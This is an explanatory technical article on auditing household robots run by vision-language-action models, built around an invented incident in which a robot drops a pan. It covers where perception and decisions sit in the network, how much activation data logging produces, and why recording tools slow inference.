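# Auditing AI perception and reasoning: the limits of logging model activations

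## What an AI system computes between sensing and acting, and what an audit needs

Auditing an AI system after an accident means using the surviving evidence to work out what the system took in, what it computed and why it acted as it did. For a robot that runs on a neural network, that evidence can include the network's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces as it runs. Activations contain the information the network has extracted from its camera images and the information that leads it to choose one movement over another. They normally last for milliseconds. Engineers can save them, recompute them later from recorded inputs, or keep a smaller record instead, and the choice affects speed, storage and the privacy of anyone in view of the camera.

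The example throughout is an invented incident. A household robot is clearing a stove while its owner stands beside it. It reaches for a frying pan, closes its gripper a few centimetres before the handle is between the jaws, catches the edge, lifts, and drops the pan next to the owner's foot. An investigator wants to know whether the robot's software misjudged the handle's position or located it correctly but started closing the gripper too soon, two errors that look the same on video.

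The incident is invented, but robots of this kind exist. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a humanoid from the California company Figure that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. In the company's tests, it finished 56% of whole tasks.

### From camera frame to gripper command

Such a robot often runs a vision-language-action model, or VLA policy, which is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as a probability distribution π(A | o), where the observation o consists of camera images, the instruction and usually the robot's own joint positions,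 and A is a short run of future actions.

Suppose the robot at the stove runs OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 that is old by the field's standards but easy to follow through a single step. The software cuts the camera image, which is 224 by 224 pixels, into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and two vision encoders each turn every patch into a vector. The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, and a small network called a projector maps the result into the input space of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The language model also receives the instruction ("put the pan in the sink"), split into words and pieces of words.

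Each image patch and each piece of a word now occupies one position in a sequence. These items are usually called tokens, and they need not be text. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any input or output slot, whether it holds a word, an image patch or a robot action. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) estimates that image tokens generally outnumber instruction tokens by about ten to one.

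Llama 2 has 32 layers and carries one vector of 4,096 numbers per position through all of them. This vector is called the residual stream, or hidden state. Each layer computes a function f of the vector x and adds the result back, so x becomes x + f(x). One part of f processes each position separately, and the other part, attention, moves information between positions. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one (each weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key), and adds up the values in those proportions. The position where the model is about to write a gripper command can therefore use information from image patches that show the handle.

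After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one. OpenVLA's developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with action tokens, each standing for one of 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. A complete action takes seven tokens. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) lists them as three shifts in position, three rotations and the state of the gripper. The gripper token comes last, so in the stove incident the model chose the fatal command, a single token, after it had fixed the six numbers for the arm.

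A forward pass is one complete run of an input through all the layers. The first pass, called the prefill, reads the whole image and instruction at once and produces the first action token. The other six tokens each need a further pass, in a phase called the decode. The model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole sequence for every new token. The arm then moves a little, the camera delivers a new image, and the cycle repeats. OpenVLA completes about six cycles a second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, a task as simple as moving a drinks can might take dozens of cycles for RT-2, the Google model that introduced the term VLA in 2023.

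Many newer policies produce the action differently. In π0, a separate set of weights called the action expert starts from random noise and refines it over ten steps into a chunk of 50 actions. The model processes the observation once, caches its keys and values, and recomputes only the action tokens at each step, so it has a prefill but no token-by-token decode. Its successor, π0.5, remains a common starting point for household robots, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an account of a competition entry.

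At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second of motion. If the robot at the stove executed the whole chunk, the command to close could have been computed from a frame almost a second old, taken when the arm was still well short of the handle. An investigator who studied the frame from the moment of closing would then be studying the wrong input.

The VLA does not always issue the robot's commands. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common humanoid design with three parts: a vision-language model that interprets the request, a VLA that produces commands, and a controller that coordinates the body. The paper's own robot has no VLA and instead uses a large general model to call motor skills from a library. The entry in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* combines the approaches, using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. An investigator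 therefore has to find out which program controlled the gripper before asking what the robot computed.

### Where perception and reasoning sit in the network

A request for a robot's "perception state" or "reasoning state" is useful only if it defines those terms, because the robot's software does not keep a file for each.

A perception state can reasonably mean the activations from which one could read facts about the scene, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. It differs from the camera image because the network may extract the wrong position for the handle even when the image shows it clearly.

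"Reasoning state" is a looser term. Some policies generate text before they move. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, for example, adapts OpenVLA to produce written reasoning and action tokens in one sequence. In other designs, a slow model passes a fast one a vector that no person can read. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists eight kinds of output that VLA systems generate either as steps toward a movement or as the movement itself, including language descriptions, trajectories, latent representations and reasoning. Plain OpenVLA generates no written reasoning and passes no such vector, so the only candidate for its reasoning state is the set of activations that are relevant to the coming action.

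*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) separates state concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped", from decision concepts, such as "the gripper closes next", and looks for both in the activations of working policies. One example closely resembles the stove incident. A gripper closes short of a bowl, and an observer cannot tell whether the robot misjudged the position or decided to close too early. If the feature for the coming closure is active while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is not, the method reports an early decision to close.

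Such features are hard to find because of superposition. A network represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity spreads over many coordinates. Ahmed and colleagues found no single coordinate in one layer of OpenVLA that tracked a nameable concept with at least 90% precision on episodes set aside for the test. In policies with an action expert, some raw coordinates did follow the direction of motion, but information about the scene was much more scattered. A full dump of the activations from the one control step before the pan fell would give an investigator more than 33 million numbers from the residual stream alone, with no labels to show which ones relate to the handle.

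### Why activations disappear

A processor running a trained network needs an activation only until the operations that read it have finished. Once layer 13 has read the output of layer 12 and added its own result, nothing later in the computation refers to the old value, so the software gives that memory to another operation, which overwrites it. During training, the software keeps activations from the whole forward pass because the procedure that adjusts the weights works backward through them. A robot at a stove isn't adjusting its weights, so its software doesn't need to keep activations for this purpose.

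The KV cache stays in memory somewhat longer because it is used to compute later tokens. But OpenVLA discards it at the end of each step, because a new camera frame changes the image tokens and everything computed from them. Some navigation models carry a cache from one step to the next; Kadam and Parsa give StreamVLN as an example. That cache still holds only keys and values, which are projections of the residual stream, not the stream itself.

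Most VLA policies carry very little from one step to the next. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives one image and one instruction at each step, with no history, and Kadam and Parsa find the same of most models in their survey. If the robot misjudged the handle in one step, that misjudgement affects the next step only through the arm's new position and the new image. The policy keeps no memory of the approach to the pan for anyone to consult afterwards. The weights remain, unchanged by the accident, along with any inputs and outputs that were saved to disk.

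### Four questions about the pan

"What did the robot perceive, and why did it close?" runs together several questions that call for different evidence.

An auditor can establish what the sensors delivered from the recorded images, joint readings and timestamps, without any data from inside the network. These records can help show whether the lens was greasy or a frame arrived late. The input must be recorded in the form the network received. A security camera in the kitchen may show the handle sharply, but OpenVLA received an image of only 224 by 224 pixels, in which a thin handle might fill part of a patch or two.

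To find out what the model represented, the investigator needs activations, saved or recomputed, and a way to read them. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. A probe might indicate that the network had located the handle correctly, but that would not be enough to conclude that the timing was at fault.

An audit also needs to establish which representation caused the action. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Probes recovered the newly named object almost without error from the activations of two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but the robots mostly went for the original object. In physical trials, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and the requested one 10.8%; for GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2%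 and 4.2%. The probes had an easy task because they read the positions that held the instruction, where the object's name had just been entered. Even so, the results show that information can be present in a network and easy to read while something else controls the robot's action.

Evidence about causes comes from intervention. Ahmed and colleagues fixed one feature of OpenVLA at a high value while the policy ran in simulation, and for twelve of fourteen motion concepts the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random directions of equal strength barely moved the arm. But in the same test on π0.5, raising the feature for motion along +x cut the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06. The feature affected the right axis with the opposite sign, so an investigator who relied on its name would have got its effect backwards. A log of activations, however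 complete, therefore cannot alone establish what a feature causes, and an auditor has to rerun the model with its activations changed.

An auditor needs to check that the record is authentic, because the robot's manufacturer usually controls its logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of records in four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained, where changing one entry breaks the links after it; and signed, where an outsider can verify the record without trusting the system that made it. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the entry since it was signed, but not that the recorder captured the right frame.

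Nian and colleagues write about software agents that send emails and query databases. Their unit of audit is the action that matters under some policy, and they expressly exclude "every latent model state". For many purposes they are right. A court deciding who pays for the foot may need only a record that the gripper received a close command at a given moment, from a given program, under a given instruction. But the manufacturer cannot tell from that record whether to fix the handling of images or the timing of the grasp. Nian and colleagues also concede that robots with physical effects may need more than their framework provides.

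Their treatment of missing data applies unchanged to robots. Checking a rule against a record can show that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. For example, a rule might allow the gripper to close only when the handle is between its jaws. If nothing in the log indicates where the handle was, an auditor cannot determine whether the robot complied, however many other entries the log contains.

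### Logging, monitoring and audit

Logging means writing data to storage while the system runs, without interpreting them. The amount of data depends on whether the log holds camera frames, commands or activations. Some laws set a minimum that must be logged.

Real-time monitoring requires a judgement made in time to act. The monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built turns internal features into a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row. On π0.5 in simulation, the alarm came a median of 10 steps after the failure began. A monitor like this might halt the arm before the lift. It could do so without saving any of the features or scores, which would leave an investigator with only the time of the alarm.

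Nian and colleagues define auditing as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. They define auditability as the property of a system that makes this possible. Because an audit happens afterwards, it can spend days on one second of motion and use tools far too slow for a moving robot. However, it cannot add a field that nobody captured, or add protections to a record that were missing when it was written.

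One piece of software may do more than one of these jobs. Aegis, a program that Nian and colleagues use as evidence, checks each of a software agent's tool calls before it runs, blocks it if necessary, and signs a record of the decision. But doing one job well is little evidence that a system does another well. For example, a robot may stop itself in time without recording why it had to, or drop a pan despite keeping perfect logs.

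## How much data the internal states amount to

An engineer can calculate the size of an activation log before recording anything, because it depends only on the model's dimensions, the number of tokens and the precision of the numbers. For a robot like the one at the stove, the residual stream alone comes to about 1.3 terabytes (TB) an hour, nearly 500 times as much data as the input images.

### The two formulas

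If the software saves the residual stream once after every layer, at every position, the volume is

residual stream bytes = layers × width × bytes per number × tokens

A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and numbers of 2 bytes each produces 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, about a quarter of a megabyte (MB). A text of 4,096 tokens, or several pages, produces about 1 gigabyte (GB).

The text takes up far less space than its activations. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features) on a language model of the same width, counts 2 bytes for a token of text and 8 kilobytes (KB) for its activation in a single layer. The activations are therefore 4,096 times as large as the text for one layer and 131,072 times as large for 32 layers.

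Attention weights follow a different rule. Each layer runs several copies of the attention computation side by side, called heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions:

attention bytes = layers × heads × tokens² × bytes per number

With 32 heads, the 4,096-token text produces 34 GB of attention weights, 32 times the size of its residual stream. The ratio of the second formula to the first is heads × tokens / width, which for this model is tokens / 128, so the attention weights take less room than the residual stream only when the input is under 128 tokens. About half of the attention weights are zeros, because no position draws on later ones, and a sensible file format would leave those out. Even so, at 100,000 tokens the residual stream takes 26 GB and the attention weights take 20 TB, or 10 TB without the zeros.

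### One control step at the stove

OpenVLA's language model has the same dimensions as this example, including the 32 heads (*ROCKET*, 2026). It also uses 2-byte numbers by default.

The model processes about 280 tokens per step: 256 for the image, 18 for the instruction and the fixed wording around it, and six for the action. The action has a seventh token, the gripper command, but it is not fed back into the model. The residual stream for one step is 280 × 262,144 bytes, or 73 MB. At five steps a second, that is 367 MB per second, or 1.3 TB per hour. After 41 seconds, the log would exceed the 15 GB of memory needed to run the model.

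The attention weights add 32 × 32 × 280² × 2 bytes, about 160 MB per step. That is 0.8 GB a second and 2.9 TB an hour.

Five steps a second is a realistic rate for this model. Its developers tested it on robot arms with 5 Hz controllers, and it runs at six steps a second on an RTX 4090. *Focusing on What Matters* measured 284 milliseconds per action on an RTX A5000, a workstation card. That is 3.5 actions a second, which would reduce the residual stream data to 258 MB a second.

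A slower robot can still produce as large a log, however, if each step has more tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measured only 1.8 actions a second from OpenVLA after adding wrist cameras. Each extra camera adds 256 image tokens, so a step with two extra cameras would have 792 tokens and a residual stream of 208 MB. At 1.8 steps a second, the residual stream would come to 374 MB a second, almost exactly the original figure. The attention weights, which grow with the square of the token count, would nearly triple to 2.3 GB a second.

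Storing the model's weights in fewer bits does little to shrink the log either. *OpenVLA* reports that 4-bit weights cut the model's memory use from 16.8 GB to 7.0 GB, but the log holds activations, which usually stay at 2 bytes each in such a setup.

π0, the policy that produces actions in chunks, gives similar totals per call. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, describe its main network as having 18 layers, a width of 2,048 and 8 heads, and they assume 800 tokens: three camera images and a 32-token instruction. The formulas give 59 MB for the residual stream and 184 MB for the attention weights. The action expert, if it is half as wide, adds about 18 MB of residual stream over its ten refinement steps.

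The amount of data per second depends on how often the robot calls the model. A robot that executes whole chunks needs only one call a second, which produces 77 MB of residual stream data a second. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues also calculate an upper limit of 19 calls a second for π0 on the Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots. At that rate, the residual stream would come to 1.5 GB a second.

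Measured speeds vary even more. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLA models on a Jetson AGX Thor and found that one call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Model size explained very little of the difference. An estimate of log volume therefore has to start from the timing of the particular policy and robot rather than from a parameter count.

These totals also leave out the residual streams of OpenVLA's two vision encoders, where an error about the handle could begin. Saving them would add roughly 30 MB per step. The totals leave out the KV cache as well. OpenVLA's keys and values are each as wide as its residual stream, so saving its cache would take 147 MB per step. In π0 the heads share their keys and values, and the cache for one step is only about 13 MB.

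### Cameras, depth sensors and lidar

An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte for each of three colours, takes up 151 KB. Five images a second add up to 2.7 GB an hour, while the residual stream that the model computes from them takes up 1.3 TB an hour.

The robot's sensors usually produce more data than the model receives. A 640 by 480 pixel colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces 28 MB a second before compression. A depth camera with the same resolution and frame rate, storing a 2-byte distance for each pixel, produces 18 MB a second. Together they produce about an eighth as much data as the residual stream.

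Self-driving cars generate far more sensor data than that, though estimates differ. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at over 8 gigabits a second, which is 1 GB a second or 3.6 TB an hour. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives on the order of 10 GB a minute, or 0.6 TB an hour. The household robot's residual stream falls between these two rates, even though it comes from one modest network processing one small image of a stove.

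Much of the car's data comes from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Published figures for a single unit differ. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) gives 307 megabits (38 MB) a second for a lidar with 128 beams, while *Been There, Scanned That* (Khalid, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 gigabit (125 MB) a second for 2.6 million points. The higher figure works out to 48 bytes per point, which is more than needed for three coordinates and a brightness value, so file format probably explains part of the gap. For a car with several units, Khalid and colleagues estimate 22 TB in ten hours of driving, which would take about 40 hours to upload over a fast WiFi connection.

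Sensor data compress well because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next. Schafhalter and colleagues estimate that a single car camera produces 60 to 225 MB of raw data a second, whereas the streamed camera in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* needs 1 MB a second.

Khalid and colleagues compress lidar scans by comparing them with scans from earlier drives along the same route and storing mainly the points that differ. In their tests, comparing each scan with the previous one reduced the data by a factor of 1.9, and comparing it with an old scan from the same place reduced the data by a factor of 5.4. Their complete system reached a factor of 210, with an error of up to 15 centimetres. That error may be acceptable for reconstructing a road junction, but it would erase the evidence that the gripper at the stove missed the handle by a few centimetres.

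Activations seem to compress much less. The best indication comes from an archive that an interpretability company built from a very large language model.

### What researchers have stored

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model with a trillion parameters, while it read 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The recording took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. The layer's activation for each token is 7,168 numbers, which would take up 14.3 KB uncompressed at 2 bytes per number. If Goodfire recorded at that precision, compression saved only about a quarter of the space. Recording all 61 layers at the same rate would have taken about 2,000 TB.

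In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) had language models write out solutions to 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, several times each. Their published archive, which holds sampled activations from eleven of the models, is roughly 3 TB. They saved only five layers of each model and every tenth token. For a model with 28 layers, the shallowest of the eleven, this keeps one vector in 56. A full recording of the residual stream would have exceeded 160 TB.

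The largest figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which reports storing about 110 PB of data to produce interpretability tools for the company's Gemma 3 language models. One reason for the size is that the tools cover five models and three places in every layer: the output of attention, the output of the part that processes each position separately, and the residual stream after both (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

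All three projects collected activations for research, which needs them from a huge variety of inputs. An accident investigation may need only a few seconds from one robot, and the full residual stream from the last 30 seconds at the stove would fit into 11 GB. Even in research, some teams avoid the storage altogether. *Llama Scope* had the language model produce activations during training, held them briefly in a buffer and then replaced them.

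### Keeping a part of the record

Each formula is a product, so cutting any factor cuts the total in proportion. For the robot at the stove, at five steps a second, the choices give the following totals.

| What the log keeps | Per step | Per second | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, all layers and heads | 160 MB | 0.8 GB | 2.9 TB |
| Residual stream, all layers and positions | 73 MB | 367 MB | 1.3 TB |
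| Residual stream, one layer, all positions | 2.3 MB | 11 MB | 41 GB |
| Residual stream, all layers, last position | 262 KB | 1.3 MB | 4.7 GB |
| Residual stream, one layer, last position | 8 KB | 41 KB | 147 MB |
| Input image, uncompressed | 151 KB | 0.75 MB | 2.7 GB |

The smallest of these logs is close to what researchers already use for monitoring. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes software that records one vector from a chosen layer at each control step. The software overwrites its buffer on each pass, so only the vector from the step's last pass remains. This is a wider vector from inside the layer, with 11,008 numbers in Llama 2, and takes up 22 KB per step, or about 0.4 GB an hour.

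In OpenVLA, the last pass produces the gripper command, so its activations would be a good place to look for the decision to close, but a worse one to look for the handle's location. Attention may have carried the location to the position processed in that pass, but it may also have left most of it at the image patches, which the log would not contain. Logging one layer at all positions covers the patches and produces 41 GB an hour, but this helps only if the engineers picked a layer where the location is readable.

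Skipping steps is riskier. If the robot saved the full residual stream at every tenth step, the rate would fall to 37 MB a second, but the log would hold only one sample every two seconds. The step at which the gripper closed would be missing nine times out of ten. Gjølbye and colleagues could accept such gaps because they were studying the overall path of a long computation, but an investigator usually wants one particular moment.

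Attention weights don't have to be stored in full either. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each head's weights at a position to one number, the share of attention that goes to earlier tokens. For the stove robot, this would cut 160 MB per step to about 0.6 MB. But the summary would not show which image patches the model drew on when it closed the gripper, which is the main reason to want the attention weights in this case.

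### Which connections can carry the data

The residual stream uses little of the memory bandwidth in the robot's computer. The Jetson AGX Thor that Xu and colleagues tested has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second, and the residual stream's 367 MB a second is about 0.13% of that. Whether a drive can write 367 MB a second for hours, and how soon it wears out, depends on the drive installed.

Getting the data off the robot is harder. The complete residual stream, at 367 MB a second, requires 2.9 gigabits a second. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues list typical upload rates of 10 gigabits a second for fast wired Ethernet, 2 gigabits for WiFi 7, 560 megabits for WiFi 6 and 80 megabits for 5G. Only the wired link is fast enough for the complete residual stream. Either version of WiFi could carry a single layer, which slightly exceeds the 5G rate, and even 4G could easily carry one vector per step.

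For the robot with one camera, the attention weights and the residual stream together take up 9.4 gigabits a second, which nearly fills the fast Ethernet link. With three cameras, the attention weights alone would need 18 gigabits a second.

Sending internal states over a network can be slow, even for a single step. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues calculated that π0's KV cache for one step would take 12 milliseconds to travel from a server to a robot over a fast cable, 44 over WiFi 7 and 258 over 5G. At five steps a second, the 5G transfer would still be running when the next step began.

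A data centre produces more data to record because one machine handles many conversations at once. Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens a second on one server with eight graphics processors while recording a single layer. That is about 200 MB a second before compression, less than the robot's complete residual stream. Recording all 61 layers of Kimi K2 at the same speed would produce 12 GB a second, or more than a petabyte a day, from one server. This is ten times what the fast Ethernet link can carry.

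## Why copying activations out slows a model down

Common recording tools can double the time a model takes to run, even though recording the stove robot's residual stream would use only about 0.13% of the memory bandwidth of a robot's computer. Much of the extra time comes from the tools interrupting a computation that engineers have arranged to run without a pause.

A neural network usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), while an ordinary processor (CPU) runs the program around it, often in Python. The CPU sends operations to the GPU, which runs each one as a small program called a kernel. The CPU adds kernels to a queue without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and the GPU stays busy as long as the queue never runs empty.

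A simple recorder slows the model down by emptying the GPU's queue of work. In PyTorch, the library in which developers write most neural networks, a hook can be a Python function that runs each time a layer finishes. Suppose the function makes a synchronous copy, meaning that it copies the layer's output to the CPU's memory and waits for the copy to arrive. The GPU first has to finish everything already in the queue, because the output doesn't exist until then. The data then cross the link between the two processors, usually a PCIe connection. The Python program requests the next layer's kernels only after the data arrive, so the GPU has nothing to compute in the meantime.

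OpenVLA has 32 layers and needs seven forward passes per action, so a hook on every layer would interrupt it 224 times in each control step. In six of the seven passes, each hook would copy a single 8 KB vector, which takes almost no time to transfer, but the GPU would still have to stop for each copy.

### The optimisations that recording disturbs

Inference engines, such as vLLM and SGLang, are programs that run a model as fast as possible for many users at once. They get much of their speed from optimisations that either skip a hook or remove the data it was meant to copy.

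**Prerecorded graphs.** Decoding consists of many short kernels, and as GPUs get faster, the time the CPU spends launching them becomes a larger share of the total (*Foundry*, 2026). An engine can avoid most of this launch time by recording the whole sequence of kernels once at start-up, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. In the system described in *Cost-Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference via Cross-Tier GPU Heterogeneity* (2026), replay removed an overhead of about 28% from each decode step.

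A graph fixes the operations and the data's shapes and memory addresses. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch has 31 tokens and the nearest graph is built for 32, so the engine adds a dummy token. Prompts vary too much in length for this padding to work well, so engines commonly use graphs for decode and launch the prefill kernels one by one.

A CUDA graph contains only GPU operations, so replaying it skips Python hooks. The usual remedy is to switch the graphs off. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does this because hooks in vLLM would otherwise never run. Goodfire could also do without graphs, since it ran its model on finished texts and needed only the prefill. But OpenVLA generates six of its seven action tokens during decode, where graphs help most.

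A compiler can fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel, so the value passing between them stays in the chip's fastest memory instead of going to main memory. A hook between them forces the compiler to split the operations again.

Fusion and similar rearrangements can also cause recording errors. According to *VERS* (2026), vLLM keeps the residual stream as two separate vectors, and a hook has to add them to get the full stream. A hook that copied only the newer vector would save what the last part of the layer computed and miss everything that earlier layers added. The file would still have the right size and look normal.

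The previous section put the attention weights for one control step at 160 MB, but a modern engine never stores them in main memory. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains why. The standard method, FlashAttention, processes the keys in blocks. For each query, it keeps a running maximum m of the scores and a running sum ℓ of their exponentials. It uses each block's provisional weights to update the output, then discards them. The final weight of a key with score s is exp(s − L), where L = m + log ℓ. The kernel can compute L only after the last block, when it has already discarded the earlier scores.

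Blum and colleagues wrote a variant called FlashInspect that saves the larger weights as it runs. It keeps a key if the key's share of the sum so far exceeds a threshold τ. Since the sum only grows, a key's share can only fall, so the kernel saves every weight that ends up above τ. A second kernel afterwards removes the keys that fell below it. The weights for each query add up to one, so at most 1/τ weights can exceed τ. With a threshold of 0.05, the record holds at most 20 weights per query and head, however long the input. On Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect raised the average time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time.

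Another option is to save the queries and keys and calculate the attention weights afterward. For the gripper command at the stove, the queries from the last pass and the keys from all positions would be enough. The keys take up 73 MB per step, which is half of the KV cache.

**Reused memory.** A recorder has to copy each activation instead of just noting where it is stored, because the engine can overwrite it. In the engine described in *Hybrid JIT-CUDA Graph Optimization for Low-Latency Large Language Model Inference* (2026), all the fixed graphs share one workspace for activations, so each replay overwrites the previous one's activations. The copies need GPU memory, and engines normally give all spare GPU memory to the KV cache, so a larger recording buffer leaves room for fewer simultaneous users.

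An engine that serves many users assembles a new batch for every forward pass and lays the tokens of unrelated requests end to end. It may also split a long prompt across several passes. If a prompt begins with text that the engine has already processed, the engine reuses the cached keys and values and computes no new activations for that part, so there are none to record.

The recorder must match each row of a batch to the request it belongs to, because a mistake could file one robot's activations under another's name. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, reads the request boundaries and numbers from the engine's own scheduling data.

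Large models run on several GPUs, each of which holds part of the weights. The residual stream is complete only after the GPUs add up their partial results, and then every GPU has the same copy. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 at this point, and *vLLM-Lens* records from only one GPU. Queries and keys stay divided because each GPU handles its own attention heads. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) had each of two GPUs save its share, then joined the files offline.

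Mixed batches and split models matter if a robot sends its camera images to a shared server, but not if it runs a small policy on its own computer.

### What the ordinary tools cost

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of the common tools on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. They ran 500 requests from real chatbot conversations through Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with seven hooks in every layer, or 224 to 280 per model. The overhead was 34.0–59.8% for PyTorch hooks and 54.1–71.2% for NNsight, a library for inspecting and editing a model's internal states. NNsight also ran out of memory on the largest model with a batch of 64 requests.

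The real slowdown may be worse than these percentages suggest. DMI's code repository plots the offline test results as throughput relative to a run without recording. If the percentages are losses of throughput, a 50% overhead means the job took twice as long, not one and a half times as long.

Even under the milder interpretation, the overhead would be too high for a robot arm working at a stove. OpenVLA takes about 167 milliseconds per step on an RTX 4090, and an arm running at five steps a second has 200 milliseconds for each one. An overhead of 20% would use all the remaining time, and the lowest figure for PyTorch hooks is 34%.

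Recording fewer values still slows the model considerably. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with one hidden state per layer plus two final outputs, 34 to 42 hooks in all, NNsight's overhead still averaged 39.1%. The best of the existing methods, a hand-written generation loop around Hugging Face's Transformers library, averaged 29.1%. The library's built-in option for returning hidden states, which keeps them on the GPU until the whole batch is finished, ran out of memory at 64 requests.

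Blum and colleagues found larger slowdowns against a faster baseline, plain vLLM, which uses CUDA graphs. Modifying a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the average time per token by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, another research library. Their own system, which builds the same operation into the graph, increased it by 1.2%. They report similar results for reading activations.

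Yu and colleagues tested live serving with vLLM-Hook, an IBM plugin, copying every layer's hidden states to CPU memory. At just one request a second, the median wait for the first token was 152–252 milliseconds, compared with 12–34 milliseconds without recording. Each later token took five to eight times as long as normal. The plugin made a synchronous copy at every hook and prevented the engine from using its graphs.

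Those figures are for a version that IBM has since replaced. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign, dated 4 November, that does the copying inside the CUDA graphs by default. The paper reports "only a small decoding overhead" but gives no number.

The old version could also run with little delay if it recorded only a small amount of data. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) used the plugin to detect malicious instructions in a prompt by measuring attention in selected heads. A run took 1.072 seconds with detection and 1.060 without. This 1% slowdown is compatible with the tenfold delays in the other test because Ko and Chen timed whole responses and needed data from only a few heads, whereas Yu and colleagues exported every layer.

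### Copying without stopping the model

Asynchronous capture lets the model keep running while other parts of the system move the data. Yu and colleagues built a general tool for this, DMI-Lib (short for Deep Model Inspector), and Goodfire built its own pipeline to record Kimi K2's activations. The two designs are similar, and the example of the gripper token at the stove can illustrate both.

When layer 20 finishes its part of the last pass, a kernel copies the activation to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory. This takes very little time because the data never leave the GPU, and the model can then overwrite the original. In DMI-Lib, the engine records the copy in its CUDA graph as an ordinary GPU operation, so every replay repeats it without Python code having to trigger it.

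The reserved area in DMI-Lib is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory with one marker for the next write and another for the next read. Both markers move forward and return to the start when they reach the end. The buffer is full when the write marker catches up with the read marker. Because the block is fixed, DMI-Lib does not need to allocate memory while the model runs.

When the copy finishes, the GPU writes a 64-byte note into a second, much smaller ring that the CPU can check with little overhead. The note gives the data's position and length and marks the data as ready. Goodfire has a similar ring, but each note also holds the details needed to identify the activation and a signal that fires when the copy has finished.

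A separate CPU thread, the draining thread, watches for these notes. In DMI-Lib, it waits until it has enough of them and then moves the data in one large transfer, which is more efficient than many small ones. The data go to pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so the hardware can write to it directly while both processors do other work. Pinned memory is scarce, so another thread soon moves the data to ordinary memory and frees the space.

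The copied data arrives as a string of bytes with no indication of which layer, token or request it came from. DMI-Lib's CPU side prepares labels with this information before each pass and stores them in a queue, which is possible because the hooks that will fire and their order are already set. For each block of data, the software takes the next label from the queue, restores the original shape and splits the batch into separate requests. Goodfire's writer sorts data in a similar way and also works out each token's position in the original document when the engine has processed the document in pieces.

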